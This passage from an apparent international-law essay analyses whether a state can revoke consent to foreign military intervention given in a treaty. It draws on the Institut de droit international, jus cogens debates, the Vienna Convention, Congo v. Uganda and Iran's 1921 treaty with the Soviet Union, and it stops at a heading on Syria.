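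In the accompanying report, Hafner explained that military operations on a state's territory are so intrusive that its consent must be beyond doubt. He found that, in practice, states had rejected general rights of military interference as a justification unless the territorial state confirmed them at the time. He also cited the solidarity clause in the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, under which members help a state hit by a terrorist attack or a disaster "at the request of its political authorities". This example supports him less than he suggests, because it shows that states know how to require fresh consent when they want it. One might therefore read the absence of such wording in another treaty as deliberate.

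Hafner's example of a precise clause came from the 1977 Panama Canal treaties, which gave the United States a lasting right to use force in Panama against threats to the canal. He thought no further request was needed in each case. But he placed the arrangement outside his subject because American troops would be protecting a waterway rather than assisting Panama's government.

On revocation, he first cited the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, which covers foreign troops who stay in a country "beyond the termination of the agreement" that admitted them. He reasoned that if a state can end such an agreement unilaterally, it can also withdraw consent it gave unilaterally. This assumes that a state can end the agreement by objecting while the treaty is still in force, which is the question at issue. He argued more convincingly that even if the state had no right to revoke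 its consent, sending troops against its wishes would still be a use of force against it. The objection might breach the treaty and entitle the other party to countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps taken in response to a breach), but countermeasures may not include force.

Most members of Hafner's committee favoured letting a state withdraw its consent at any time. Budislav Vukas made withdrawal depend on a new situation emerging. Reisman, who had written about Iran's treaty in 1980, and Mahnoush Arsanjani thought it depended on the terms of the particular treaty. A discussion paper for the Naples session seems to have allowed an exception where a very specific treaty obligation ruled out revocation, though the wording is garbled.

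The debate was mostly about abuse. Mohamed Bennouna, then a judge at the International Court of Justice, said states never rely on consent alone and always add another justification, such as danger to their nationals or a humanitarian emergency. He threatened to leave the committee if it meant to create a new exception to the ban on force. Some members saw the draft as favouring powerful states over weak ones, and Ian Brownlie accused liberal colleagues of making new parts for "the old industry of intervention". Dinstein was more comfortable with military help by consent, as long as the state could revoke its consent.

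The resolution that the Institut de droit international adopted in Rhodes two years later dropped the exception for precise treaties, so Article 4(3) requires an ad hoc request under every treaty. Article 5 kept the right to withdraw consent. The fears voiced in Naples and the resolution's narrower subject probably explain why the exception was dropped. The 2009 draft covered civil wars and defined consent as either requesting or accepting assistance. The final text leaves out civil wars and defines its subject as troops that one state sends to another "upon the latter's request", which already comes close to requiring that the government ask.

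The resolution therefore supports de Wet less than it seems to. Hafner had also expressly left international organizations to other reports, and the resolution covers only one state assisting another. It is good evidence that a distinguished group of lawyers distrusted old permissions held by individual states, but extending it to an ECOWAS vote requires a further argument.

The International Law Association's committee on the use of force, whose members include de Wet, Hafner and Lieblich, was due to give a fuller answer. De Wet wrote its background paper on the timing of consent, a version of which became her 2020 article. In its 2022 interim report, the committee promised a section on treaty-based and ad hoc consent, consent given after the event, and withdrawal of consent, but took no position on them. After delays during the pandemic, the committee had until 2026 to finish. The International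 Law Association's *82nd Biennial International Law Conference Vienna 2026* lists the committee in its table of reports and resolutions for the August meeting. The final report does not seem to be generally available yet, and the full conference report is due in 2027.

### What makes force different?

Every treaty binds a state's later governments, including treaties on debts, borders and trade, so anyone who treats intervention clauses differently has to explain why.

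Part of the answer follows from Dinstein's position. A successor government that must pay compensation for objecting, but need not admit the troops, is as bound as it would be by a loan agreement, which creditors may not enforce by invasion. Those who think consent binds until the treaty ends go further and hold that the other party may intervene by force despite the objection.

They would probably reply that the treaty already gives the organization permission to enter, which it can use as a tenant uses a lease, so they are not enforcing a broken promise. Whether this is right depends on whether the permission survives the objection, which is the point in dispute. The general rule about successors therefore cannot decide the matter for either side.

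A second possible difference concerns who is entitled to speak for a people. Wippman treats effective control as a rough sign that a government has some connection with the political community it claims to represent, though he admits that the connection may be largely fictitious. If this is why a government can speak for a state, it seems odd to prefer a government that fell twenty years ago over the current one. Hafner adds that self-determination belongs to the people, so the state cannot dispose of it by consenting to foreign troops.

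This argument applies more widely than it first appears to. Lawyers who demand fresh consent generally accept an invitation from a government in effective control, even though a dictator's invitation may express the people's will no better than a treaty ratified by an elected parliament. The same objection would apply to a treaty that moves a border or leases a naval base for a century. At most, the argument gives a reason to prefer the current government to an earlier one when they disagree, and it does little to show that the current government's silence should cancel what the earlier one agreed to.

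The more practical worry is that intervening states will abuse these clauses. Kiel notes that recent clauses aim more often at protecting civilians than at securing the interests of dominant powers, but the older pattern has not disappeared. When Turkey sent troops into northern Syria in October 2019, it relied on self-defence and also on the Adana agreement of 1998, which allowed it to take necessary security measures in Syria near their common border. By then the agreement was more than twenty years old, and Syria had been in a civil war for eight years. In such a case the intervening state decides what is necessary, and the damage is very hard to undo if it decides wrongly. A rule that the territorial state can always refuse is an easy safeguard to apply, because it does not depend on anyone establishing the facts in time.

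This seems the best reason for treating force differently, though it rests more on prudence than on the nature of consent. It is most convincing where a single powerful neighbour holds the right to intervene, less convincing where a group of states must vote first, and least convincing where the government refusing the troops is killing the people the troops would protect.

### Atrocities and coups

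In her last chapter, Raube considers an exception for that case, under which a state would lose its right to revoke consent if it committed the gravest attacks on its own civilians or could not prevent them. She proposes as the standard the responsibility to protect, the principle that each state must protect its population from mass atrocities and that other states may have to act if it fails. She is developing a suggestion that Lieblich made in 2013. She calls the result a potential bridge to humanitarian intervention, although her version still requires the state to have consented beforehand.

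Kiel points out that without this exception, critics could say that a revocable clause is pointless on Raube's view, especially as she gives fresh consent priority whenever it exists. The exception lets the clause operate against a government's will, but it also brings Raube close to the view she rejects.

How far Raube's view allows a later objection depends on the treaty clause. The crimes that trigger Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act are largely those for which a government would lose its right to revoke consent, so a finding that allowed the Union to intervene would almost always defeat the government's objection too. The ECOWAS clause on coups is different because a coup can occur without a massacre. Raube's general rule would still apply to such a coup, and the state could revoke its consent.

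Raube also considers a justification based on "soft paternalism". A state under a regime that commits atrocities may be unable to form a proper will, so outsiders who rely on its earlier consent are carrying out what it really wants. Kiel dislikes the phrase because it suggests that the intervening state knows best, while Raube's theory is supposed to rest on the consenting state's own decision. The idea also departs from ordinary law, under which, according to Wippman, an effective government's right to oppose intervention does not generally depend on how it gained power or how it uses it.

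Disqualifying a government has one partial precedent. During decolonization, most UN members came to think that a government could not invite foreign troops to help it against a movement fighting colonial or racist rule, though it kept its authority to represent the state on most other subjects. That exception reduced the amount of lawful force, because it took away a power to invite force. Raube's exception would take away a government's power to refuse force, which states may be much less willing to accept, particularly after Libya in 2011. Kiel thinks the use of a Security Council mandate to bring down Muammar Gaddafi damaged many states' trust in the responsibility to protect.

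The part about governments that cannot prevent atrocities looks too broad. A government losing a war against rebels who massacre villagers has done nothing to forfeit its right to object, and it may have sensible reasons for refusing a particular neighbour's troops.

A limit on revocation just after a coup, of the kind Niyo suggests, may not restrict the state's right to revoke at all in the first days, because those who seized power may not yet speak for the state. Hafner's 2009 draft treated a recognized government as still effective after a brief loss of control if it could be expected to return to power soon. When mutinous troops took the capital of Tanganyika in 1964, President Julius Nyerere asked Britain for help, and the British intervention drew little comment at the UN. The soldiers' objection does not count in a situation like that, and Raube can accept this without changing her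 theory.

The claim that coup leaders cannot revoke the clause becomes harder to defend once they control the country and other governments have started to deal with them. If they still cannot revoke it, the reason must be that the treaty takes precedence over the present authorities, as Buchan and Tsagourias maintain. Barring revocation for a few weeks could be a reasonable compromise, since it would give ECOWAS time to act and stop coup leaders from cancelling the clause as soon as they take power. But the bar would need a fixed end date, which neither the Protocol nor general international law provides.

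## Whether a state can waive the ban on force in advance

Raube and Corten both rely on the ban on force being a peremptory norm, which states cannot set aside by agreement. Raube uses this to explain why a state can revoke its consent, and Corten uses it to explain why a treaty clause is not enough. On the argument behind both positions, an intervention clause is an agreement to set the ban aside and is therefore void. An operation that rests on the clause alone is then unlawful, whether the territorial state objects or stays silent.

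If this is right, the intervening side cannot rely on *pacta sunt servanda*, because it covers only treaties in force. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when the parties conclude it. Under Article 64, an existing treaty becomes void and terminates if it conflicts with a new peremptory norm. The International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022), a set of 23 conclusions with commentary, restates both rules. Article 53 would apply to the African clauses and probably to the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, while Article 64 would apply to Iran's 1921 treaty.

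Lawyers dispute two steps in this argument: that the ban on force is peremptory, and that an intervention clause sets it aside.

### How much of the ban is peremptory?

The Commission attached a list of eight peremptory norms to its 2022 conclusions. The list includes the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity and torture, and the right of self-determination, but not the ban on force as a whole. Buchan and Tsagourias cite the list when they deny that the ban is peremptory.

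The list is weak evidence for that. The International Law Commission said the list was incomplete and only gathered norms it had called peremptory in earlier work, without testing them against its own criteria. In 1966 the Commission had called the Charter's law on the use of force a "conspicuous example" of a peremptory rule. Gaja (2006), in *Fourth report on responsibility of international organizations*, still wrote that the ban was widely recognized as peremptory.

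There is some reason for doubt, though. Almost every state accepts the ban, but the Commission's criteria also require a very large and representative majority to accept that it allows no derogation, which is harder to show for a minor border incident than for an invasion. States have also been cautious about the Commission's conclusions. The Commission asked the General Assembly to commend them to governments, but the Assembly could not agree on a response in 2022 and postponed the matter. The draft resolution that followed, the UN General Assembly's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2023), takes note of the conclusions and of governments' comments on them.

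If only the ban on aggression is peremptory, a clause that allows a brief rescue mission might be valid. But foreign troops may have to defeat a country's army to restore a president it has overthrown, and without valid consent such a campaign would be hard to distinguish from aggression. The narrow view therefore does little to justify the larger operations that the African clauses allow. For those operations, the important question is whether an intervention clause sets the ban aside at all.

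### Consent as a defence or as part of the ban

The Commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility contain the general rules on breaches of international law and their consequences. Under Article 20, a state's valid consent to an act precludes the wrongfulness of that act, as long as it stays within the limits of the consent. Under Article 26, neither consent nor any other defence in the Articles applies when the act breaches a peremptory norm. The Commission later adopted the same rule for international organizations, so ECOWAS would be in no better position than a single state.

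If consent to force is a defence of this kind, and the ban is peremptory, no consent can make force lawful, whether a state gives it in a treaty or at the time of the intervention. France's 2013 operation in Mali, which relied on an invitation from the interim president, would have been illegal. Butchard draws the same conclusion about fresh consent in *Territorial Integrity, Political Independence, and Consent*, but almost nobody accepts it. To avoid it, anyone who regards consent as a defence has to deny that the ban is peremptory, at least for force used with consent.

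The other account, Crawford's, avoids the problem by making consent part of the ban. In 1999 he wrote that some peremptory norms have an "intrinsic" element of consent. On this account, if a state consents, there is no breach to excuse, so Article 26 does not apply. Buchan and Tsagourias consider this the most widely held view. Corten also holds it, writing that a government's consent moves an operation out of the law on force and into ordinary friendly relations between states.

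The commentary to Article 26 leaves room for this account. No state can release another from the bans on genocide or torture, by treaty or otherwise, but the commentary adds that a state's consent may be relevant to some peremptory norms. Its example is a state that allows foreign troops onto its territory for a lawful purpose. The example is cautious, since troops can be present without fighting anyone, and it does not specify which purposes are lawful. The commentary also leaves other rules to determine when consent is valid.

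This is also the best answer to the comparison with torture. The ban on torture protects individuals, and their government has no power to give that protection away, whereas the ban on force protects the state, which can sensibly decide that it wants foreign soldiers on its territory. The contrast is not perfect, because the ban on force also protects the population. But it explains why lawyers accept a government's request for troops even though they would never accept consent to torture.

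### Limits on what a state can agree to

Crawford wrote that if the ban on force is peremptory, consent that excludes it entirely from the relations between two states is invalid. On this view, a treaty that let one state attack another whenever it liked would be invalid. Most intervention clauses are narrower. For example, one trigger in the ECOWAS Protocol is the overthrow of an elected government, and that trigger alone leaves the ban in place for other situations. The Protocol's final trigger, any other situation the council may decide on, comes much closer to removing the ban.

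Butchard complains that Crawford did not explain where Article 2(4) contains the element of consent, or what its limits are. He bases his own answer on the article's wording, which bans force against a state's territorial integrity or political independence, and also force that is inconsistent in any other way with the purposes of the United Nations. Butchard thinks consent affects only the first prohibition. A state can let others in because its territory and independence belong to its sovereignty, but one state cannot waive the UN's purposes, so force that conflicts with them remains unlawful even if the state has agreed to it.

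Corten derives a similar limit from self-determination. He thinks an intervention is unlawful, even at a government's request, if its object or effect is to interfere with a people's choice of political regime. The Commission lists self-determination as a peremptory norm in its own right. A clause like Cuba's, which let the United States intervene to maintain a government it considered adequate, might therefore be void under modern law even if the ban on force did not invalidate it.

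These limits depend on the purpose of the force and would apply equally to a request made yesterday and a treaty from 1960, so they are not a reason to prefer fresh consent.

Butchard's account even offers some support for advance consent. In his view, the Security Council can authorize force on a member's territory because members consented to limit their own protection under Article 2(4) when they accepted the Council's powers. This supports Hathaway and colleagues' comparison with the Charter, though the Council may be a special case.

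### Gaja's distinction

Gaja instead accepted a state's consent to a specific intervention, but not a general, standing permission for another state to intervene on its own initiative.

Gaja gave no reasons at that point, but a possible reason appears earlier in the same report, where he recalls the Commission's distinction between consent to a particular situation or course of conduct and consent that concerns the underlying obligation. Only the first kind is a defence under Article 20. A standing permission to intervene looks rather like the second, because it changes what the other state owes in future instead of allowing one known act. But this reasoning treats consent as a defence, and if it is one, Article 26 would defeat the specific consent as well. Gaja's distinction makes more sense as a limit within the ban itself, much like Crawford's.

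The distinction also combines how general the consent is with who decides when to act, but treaties can separate the two. The Panama Canal treaties let American forces act only to protect the canal, which is a fairly precise purpose, but the United States decided when to act. Another treaty could describe the trigger broadly but require a court to confirm that it had occurred. Gaja's sentence does not clearly cover either arrangement. Letting the intervening state decide when to act seems more dangerous than describing the trigger broadly. In 1941, the Soviet Union invoked its 1921 treaty with Iran on its own judgment and sent in troops.

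Gaja was more tentative about regional organizations, whose powers of military intervention "could be viewed" as a breach of the peremptory norm. In a footnote to his exception for political integration, he named Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act as a possible example. He added that another explanation, either alongside integration or instead of it, might be that no peremptory norm forbids an organization to intervene over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity.

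The scope of the exception depends on which explanation is right. If political integration is the reason, the exception depends on who receives the consent, and ECOWAS could perhaps rely on it for coups as well as massacres. If the crimes are the reason, a coup without mass killing falls outside the exception. It would then also be hard to explain why Gaja's general rule forbids a single neighbour from holding the same right under a treaty.

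The International Law Commission also mentioned Article 4(h) in 2022, in a footnote about organizations whose mandates permit them to act against serious breaches of peremptory norms. The Commission is unlikely to have chosen this example if it thought the clause was void. But the footnoted sentence covers only measures consistent with international law, so it does not show that the Union may override an objection.

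The gravity of the crimes cannot justify the force either. According to the same commentary, states must use lawful means to end such breaches, and one breach of a peremptory norm does not excuse another. If force over a government's objection violates the ban, it remains a violation even when that government is committing genocide. Gaja's second explanation avoids this difficulty only because it assumes that such force falls outside the peremptory part of the ban.

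### Corten's argument and the reply to it

Corten bases his argument for fresh consent on the word "against" in Article 2(4), which forbids force against a state. Force that the state wants is not against it. A treaty may be enough to admit foreign troops who do not fight. But once they use actual force, Corten writes in a passage quoted by Buchan and Tsagourias, "only such consent can exclude the characterisation of force", meaning ad hoc consent. Without it, he thinks, the operation can be called force against the state even if an earlier treaty authorized it. The treaty would then be allowing something that a peremptory norm forbids.

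This is persuasive when the state objects. In August 1941 Iranian soldiers fought the advancing Soviet troops, and it would be odd to say that Iran's agreement in 1921 meant the Soviet Union was not using force against Iran.

Buchan and Tsagourias call the reasoning laboured. They argue that fresh consent and treaty consent cover the same conduct, so if fresh consent takes that conduct outside Article 2(4), treaty consent should too. On this view, it does not matter whether the ban is peremptory, because the ban does not apply to consensual force.

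They add that they know of no state or commentator that has claimed that the ECOWAS treaty, the African Union's Constitutive Act or similar treaties are void. This is a fair point about African practice but less convincing as a general statement, because Cyprus has argued that Article IV of the Treaty of Guarantee would be void if it allowed force, and Gaja at least raised the possibility for regional organizations.

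The point about conduct also shows less than their argument requires. A guest and a trespasser may do the same things in a house and differ only in whether they have the owner's permission. Invited and uninvited troops may also act identically, so their conduct cannot show whether the state still consents. The point rebuts the objection that a treaty is the wrong kind of instrument for consent to force, but not the objection that the state gave valid consent in the treaty and has since withdrawn it.

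Corten's argument has the opposite weakness, because he says little about a state that stays silent. If the government has said nothing and its army does not resist, the treaty may be the only evidence of what the state wants, and the force is not obviously "against" the state. Corten could reply that a state must express its consent, but a ratified treaty is an express statement. His point about the word "against" therefore fits Raube's view better than his own.

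### What the definition leaves open

Corten, Raube, and Buchan and Tsagourias can all agree that force breaches Article 2(4) only if the state has not consented to it. They disagree about intervention clauses because this definition does not specify when the consent must exist. Consent given in a treaty that is still in force might be enough. Alternatively, the state might need not to have changed its mind since consenting, or it might need to consent to the particular operation.

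The table shows how little the choice between the two accounts settles.

| | The ban on force is peremptory | The ban on force is not peremptory |
|---|---|---|
| Consent is a defence | No consent works, not even a request made yesterday | Valid consent works, but it remains open when the state must give it and how long it lasts |
| Lack of consent is part of the ban | The same question remains open | The same question remains open |

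Article 20 allows a state to consent in advance or while the act is under way, but it also leaves open whether advance consent survives a later refusal. International law seems to include both consent that a state can withdraw and consent that it cannot. For example, a state cannot reclaim a province it transferred by treaty just because it changes its mind, but it can presumably end an interview after allowing foreign detectives to question a witness.

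The appeal to peremptory norms is therefore circular on both sides, much like the earlier appeal to Article 103 against Iran's treaty. Corten must assume that treaty consent no longer counts once the state objects to show that the clause conflicts with the ban on force, while Buchan and Tsagourias must assume that it still counts to show that the ban does not apply.

Even so, on Raube's reasoning, the ban's peremptory character can matter in its own right. If a state cannot contract out of the ban, a clause allowing intervention could be valid only if the state can revoke it. A state that stayed silent would not need to consent again under such a clause.

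Most modern clauses can be revoked. A member of ECOWAS can leave after a year's notice, so it gives up its power to refuse intervention only for a limited time. States accept comparable delays in other important treaties, and it is hard to say when a delay becomes a surrender of that power. Cuba's 1903 treaty, which had no exit, would clearly be a surrender. A one-year notice period is a much less clear case, although an invasion could easily take place within that year.

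Another argument rests on the interests of other states. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, all states have a legal interest in peremptory norms, and any state may hold another responsible for a breach. If the ban is peremptory, other states can also complain about a doubtful intervention, which could matter when the territorial state's government has collapsed and cannot protest. This argument is a reason to demand clear evidence of consent, but not fresh consent in particular, since a published treaty may be clearer than a president's disputed telephone call.

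### Void, narrowed or overridden

If an intervention clause conflicted with a peremptory norm when the treaty was concluded, the whole treaty would be void, which is much more than most critics of these clauses want. The parties could not save the rest of the treaty by removing the clause. Article 4(h) is one paragraph of the treaty that founded the African Union, so if it conflicted with such a norm, the Union would lose the legal basis for its existence.

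The rule is less strict for treaties that predate the norm. The rest of such a treaty can remain in force if the clause is separable, if it was not an essential basis of the parties' consent, and if continuing without it would not be unjust. Iran rejected the intervention clause of the 1921 treaty, Article 6, while the rest kept some standing. This roughly fits the rule, though Moscow could argue that Article 6 was essential to the bargain. Oddly, a 1921 treaty might lose only the clause, while a 1999 treaty with the same clause would be entirely void.

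A court would probably try to avoid finding that the treaty conflicts with the ban on force. Under the Commission's conclusions, a treaty that appears to conflict with a peremptory norm should be interpreted as consistent with that norm as far as possible. A court might therefore read a right to intervene as applying only when the government agrees or the Security Council authorizes it. This reading would keep the treaty valid, but the clause would lose most of its effect against a government that objects. The treaty's wording also limits this approach, since a right to "take action" is easier to read as excluding force than a protocol that provides for troops.

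The International Law Commission recommends that a state that wants to declare a clause void give written notice and then wait three months, the same period as in the Vienna Convention. If another state objects, the states should seek a peaceful settlement. If they have not settled the dispute after twelve months and the objecting state offers to go to the International Court of Justice, the state challenging the clause should wait for the ruling.

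The Convention also lets its parties go to the Court, although some states have made reservations to that part. The three-month period can be shorter in cases of "special urgency", which would presumably include foreign troops gathering at the border.

The procedure governs how a state challenges the treaty and does not make an intervention lawful in the meantime. A void clause has no legal force, so a state that intervened under one would never have had consent under the treaty. It would also have to undo the consequences of the intervention as far as possible. A government that sends troops under a disputed clause takes that risk even if nobody has yet formally challenged the treaty.

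Article 103 of the Charter is a less drastic way to reach the same practical result. It gives the Charter priority over a conflicting treaty but leaves that treaty in force. If an operation under Article 4(h) breached Article 2(4), the Union's members would have to refrain from it, but the Union would continue to exist.

For this reason, whether the ban is peremptory may matter less than the debate suggests. Almost every state is a UN member, and if intervention over an objection counts as force against the state, a treaty between members cannot permit it even if the ban is not peremptory. Buchan and Tsagourias therefore gain little by denying that the ban is peremptory. Their case depends on showing that treaty consent still counts when the government objects.

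Even if nobody doubted the consent, Article 103 would matter if the treaty conflicted with another duty under the Charter. If the Security Council issued a binding order to halt an operation, the intervening states would have to obey it whatever their treaty allowed. They would also need the Council's authorization under Article 53 of the Charter, regardless of the treaty, if an intervention under a regional treaty counts as enforcement action.

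## Whether an objection withdraws consent given in a treaty

Suppose an intervention clause is valid and the event it describes has occurred. The government objects, but it has not left the treaty, and leaving would take a year. Buchan and Tsagourias think the objection changes nothing until the year is over, while Raube thinks it ends the consent at once. Both sides rely on the same judgment, in which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) had to decide when the Democratic Republic of the Congo stopped consenting to Ugandan troops.

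### Congo and Uganda

Laurent-Désiré Kabila took power in Congo in May 1997 with help from Uganda and Rwanda. Rebels hostile to Uganda were operating from eastern Congo, and Kabila's government let Ugandan troops cross the border to fight them. On 27 April 1998 the two states signed a Protocol on Security along the Common Border, which provided that their armies would "co-operate in order to insure security and peace" there. Uganda then sent a third battalion, bringing its force to about 2,000.

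Within months the alliance had broken down. On 28 July Kabila published a statement that ended the Rwandan military presence and said this marked the end of the presence of all foreign forces in Congo. The statement did not mention Uganda. At a regional summit at Victoria Falls, which closed on 8 August, Congo accused Rwanda and Uganda of invading it.

Uganda argued that Congo's consent had survived Kabila's July statement, partly because the statement named only Rwanda and partly because Congo would have had to denounce the April Protocol formally. The ICJ (2005) rejected the second argument. It accepted that the Protocol could reasonably be understood to continue the authorization, but held that the Protocol "was not the legal basis for such authorization or consent" (para. 47). Congo had consented before the Protocol, so it could withdraw its consent at any time without formalities. The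 court found the July statement ambiguous but had no doubt that Congo had withdrawn any consent by 8 August at the latest.

Congo had agreed only to operations against rebels near the border, but in August Ugandan forces captured the towns of Beni, Bunia and Watsa with their airfields. The Court considered these attacks so far outside the agreement that the exact date when consent ended did not matter.

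### What the judgment decides about treaties

In Just Security's *An International Law Assessment of ECOWAS’ Threat to Use Force in Niger*, Raube cites paragraph 47 for a right to revoke consent "at any time", and adds that this right overrides the Vienna Convention when the consent is in a treaty. The Court made a narrower point in that paragraph, that Congo could withdraw its consent informally because the consent was older than the Protocol. That explains why Uganda's argument about denouncing a treaty did not apply, but it does not show that the argument was wrong.

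Buchan and Tsagourias infer that if a state can withdraw informal consent informally, it must withdraw formal consent formally. This fits the Court's reasoning somewhat better, because the judges would have had little reason to look for the source of Congo's consent if the source made no difference to how Congo could withdraw it. But it is an inference from silence, and courts often leave a legal question open when they can dispose of an argument on the facts. Buchan and Tsagourias also misread the Court when they write that it rejected the idea that a state can withdraw consent to intervention at will. In paragraph 47, the Court says Congo could do so with the consent it had given.

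The judgment is also less clear than either side suggests. In paragraph 46, the Court says that Congo would permit the troops to stay "by virtue of the Protocol", but in the next paragraph it denies that the Protocol was the legal basis. If the permission did rest partly on the Protocol, Congo ended that permission without following any procedure, which slightly supports Raube's view. Perhaps the judges meant that the Protocol confirmed an existing permission without turning it into an obligation.

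Two later treaties in the case show how clearly a treaty must express consent. The 1999 Lusaka Agreement set a timetable under which foreign forces would leave Congo after 180 days, and Uganda argued that Congo had agreed to let them stay until then. The Court disagreed because Congo had accepted a process for withdrawing the troops without accepting that their presence was lawful. The 2002 Luanda Agreement, however, expressly let Ugandan troops remain on the slopes of Mount Ruwenzori until the two states had set up security arrangements, and the Court treated this as consent. Nobody asked the Court whether Congo could have withdrawn this consent early.

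The judgment therefore does not settle whether an objection withdraws consent given in a treaty, but it gives more guidance on what counts as an objection. A government that publicly accuses its neighbour of invasion has objected, even if it never mentions consent, whereas a statement directed at someone else may be too vague to count.

### Leaving a treaty under the Vienna Convention

If the ordinary law of treaties applies, an objecting government has few options, and most of them are slow. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. Article 55 adds that a multilateral treaty does not end merely because departures leave it with fewer parties than it needed to enter into force. Under Article 56, a state cannot denounce a treaty that says nothing about leaving unless the parties meant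 to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

Under Article 44, a state also cannot withdraw from only part of a treaty unless the treaty or the parties allow it. A member of ECOWAS therefore cannot use notice under the founding treaty to escape the intervention clause while keeping free trade and free movement. But if a state relies on a separate ground for ending a treaty, such as changed circumstances, and that ground concerns only one clause, it can end that clause alone, under the same conditions that let the rest of an older treaty remain in force when one clause conflicts with a new peremptory norm.

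Article 62 lets a state invoke changed circumstances to end or withdraw from a treaty only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that results from its own breach of the treaty. In 1997 the ICJ refused to let Hungary use this rule to withdraw from a dam project it had agreed with communist Czechoslovakia, although both countries had since changed their political systems.

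This makes Article 62 nearly useless against a modern intervention clause. Coup leaders cannot call the coup an unforeseen change when the treaty lists the overthrow of an elected government as a reason to intervene. A government might have a stronger case if the other party had changed, for example from a friendly guarantor into an enemy that claimed the government's territory. But it would still have to follow the Convention's notice procedure, and foreign troops could arrive well before it ended.

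Raube can reply that revocation is not a way of leaving a treaty, so these rules do not apply to it. Article 42 makes this reply harder to sustain, because a state may end or suspend a treaty only as the treaty or the Convention allows. If a clause exists only to give permission, a government that cancels the permission seems to leave nothing of the clause in operation.

However, Article 73 of the Convention leaves aside questions about a treaty that arise from the international responsibility of a state. The Convention can therefore establish that a member of ECOWAS still owes its treaty obligations on a given day. Whether its neighbours would breach the ban on force by sending troops that day also depends on the law on force. Buchan and Tsagourias need the treaty obligation to determine whether sending troops would breach the ban, but the Convention contains no rule to that effect.

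### Consent as an international agreement

Lieblich, in *Intervention and Consent*, asks when consent to intervention is itself a treaty. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states, governed by international law. It can have any title or form and can consist of several related documents. In 1994, in a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, the ICJ treated the minutes of a meeting as a binding agreement because they recorded commitments.

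Ordinary requests for help could meet this definition. In December 1961 President Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam wrote to President John F. Kennedy that his country needed more American assistance to win its war, and Kennedy replied a week later that the United States was prepared to help. Lieblich thinks there are grounds for calling the exchange a treaty. By contrast, President Camille Chamoun of Lebanon seems to have asked informally for American troops in July 1958. His own army was surprised when the Marines landed the next day, and the American ambassador hurried to the beach to prevent a clash.

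If formal consent always required formal withdrawal, Lebanon could have sent the Marines home immediately, but South Vietnam might have had to wait a year under Article 56 because the letters contained no exit clause. Almost nobody would accept that result. The legal position of foreign troops should not depend on whether a president consented by letter or in conversation with an ambassador.

Those who think treaty consent is binding can answer by reading a request for help as lasting only as long as the government wants the help, so that a refusal ends the consent on its own terms. This reading works for Diem's letter but not for a clause whose purpose is to allow intervention without the current government's agreement. On this approach, whether a state can withdraw its consent depends on how the particular treaty is interpreted, and a clause that clearly excludes revocation would bind the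 state.

A treaty can allow a state to revoke its consent to foreign forces immediately while setting a slower procedure for leaving the treaty itself. The 2008 security agreement between the United States and Iraq required a year's notice to end the agreement, but recognized Iraq's "sovereign right" to ask American forces to leave at any time. The word "recognized" suggests that the parties thought Iraq already had this right, though one could also argue that they wrote it down because the right was uncertain.

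According to Lieblich, even an oral agreement to intervene has legal effects under customary law. The intervening state must stay within the limits of the consent, and consent obtained by unlawful force is void. Lieblich uses *pacta sunt servanda* mainly to restrain the intervening state, whereas Buchan and Tsagourias use it to hold the territorial state to its promise. He thinks that once the territorial state has withdrawn its consent, the law on the use of force applies alongside any remedies under treaty law, and the troops' continued presence can amount to aggression.

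He concludes that a government can withdraw consent given in a treaty without following the treaty's formalities. He reasons that if the right to withdraw prevails over the treaty's substance, it must also prevail over the treaty's procedure. That step is sound, but he derives the right from the peremptory character of the ban, which is circular in the same way as Corten's argument. His stronger contribution is to show that treaty consent and fresh consent are not separate kinds of consent, so a rule that treats them very differently needs a better reason than the form of the document.

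### Iran repudiates two articles

On 6 November 1979, Iran announced that it was abrogating its 1921 agreement with the Soviet Union and its 1959 agreement with the United States. The British embassy in Tehran reported Iran's repudiation of the 1921 clause to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office in *Telegram Number 1092 of 6 November* (1979). Some later accounts date the abrogation to 22 January 1980.

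The objection was to Articles 5 and 6 of the 1921 treaty, which the CIA's *Annex to NSC Item on Iran* (1959) reproduces. Article 5 required each state to keep its territory free of armed groups hostile to the other and foreign armies that threatened the other. Article 6, the intervention clause, required Russia to withdraw its troops once the danger had passed.

Iran's exit was very informal. Mehdi Bazargan's government had just resigned, revolutionaries were holding the American embassy, and the British telegram described governmental authority as "in question". The American chargé d'affaires had received no communication about Iran's agreement with the United States. The telegram does not record whether Moscow had received one.

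If treaty consent binds until the treaty ends, Iran's announcement probably did not withdraw its consent. The 1921 treaty had no general exit clause, Iran did not give a year's notice, and Iran wanted to drop two articles while keeping the rest. The Vienna Convention does not apply directly to a treaty of 1921, but its rules on these points largely reflect what lawyers took to be customary law. Moscow could also have pointed out that it had given up tsarist loans and concessions in Iran in the same treaty, perhaps in return for the two articles.

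Iran had other arguments, though. *Termination of the USSR's Treaty Right of Intervention in Iran* suggests that the UN Charter might already have ended Article 6. Under Article 59 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty ends if all its parties later conclude another on the same subject and the two are too incompatible to apply together. Iran and the Soviet Union both joined the United Nations in 1945. If Reisman is correct, the right of intervention had already lapsed 34 years before Iran announced its end in 1979. But this argument is circular in the same way as the one about Article 103.

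The change in circumstances since 1921 may be a better ground. The Soviet envoy's note of December 1921 had tied both articles to the threat from the fallen tsarist regime, and no tsarist army remained in 1979. On that reading, Iran hardly needed to repudiate the articles, because nothing could trigger them. It still had a practical reason to do so, since the Soviet Union had invoked Article 6 in 1941 despite the note.

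Raube's approach gives a simpler answer in Iran's case. The announcement was a refusal, so it ended the permission for any future intervention, whatever happened to the treaty. But the refusal may not be permanent. If the clause survives, a later government might be able to drop the objection and revive the permission without a new treaty. To remove that risk, a state must end the clause, either with the other party's agreement or by another valid means. The Soviet Union never sent troops to Iran under Article 6 after the announcement, so the two states did not have to settle the point.

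### Syria and the Adana agreement

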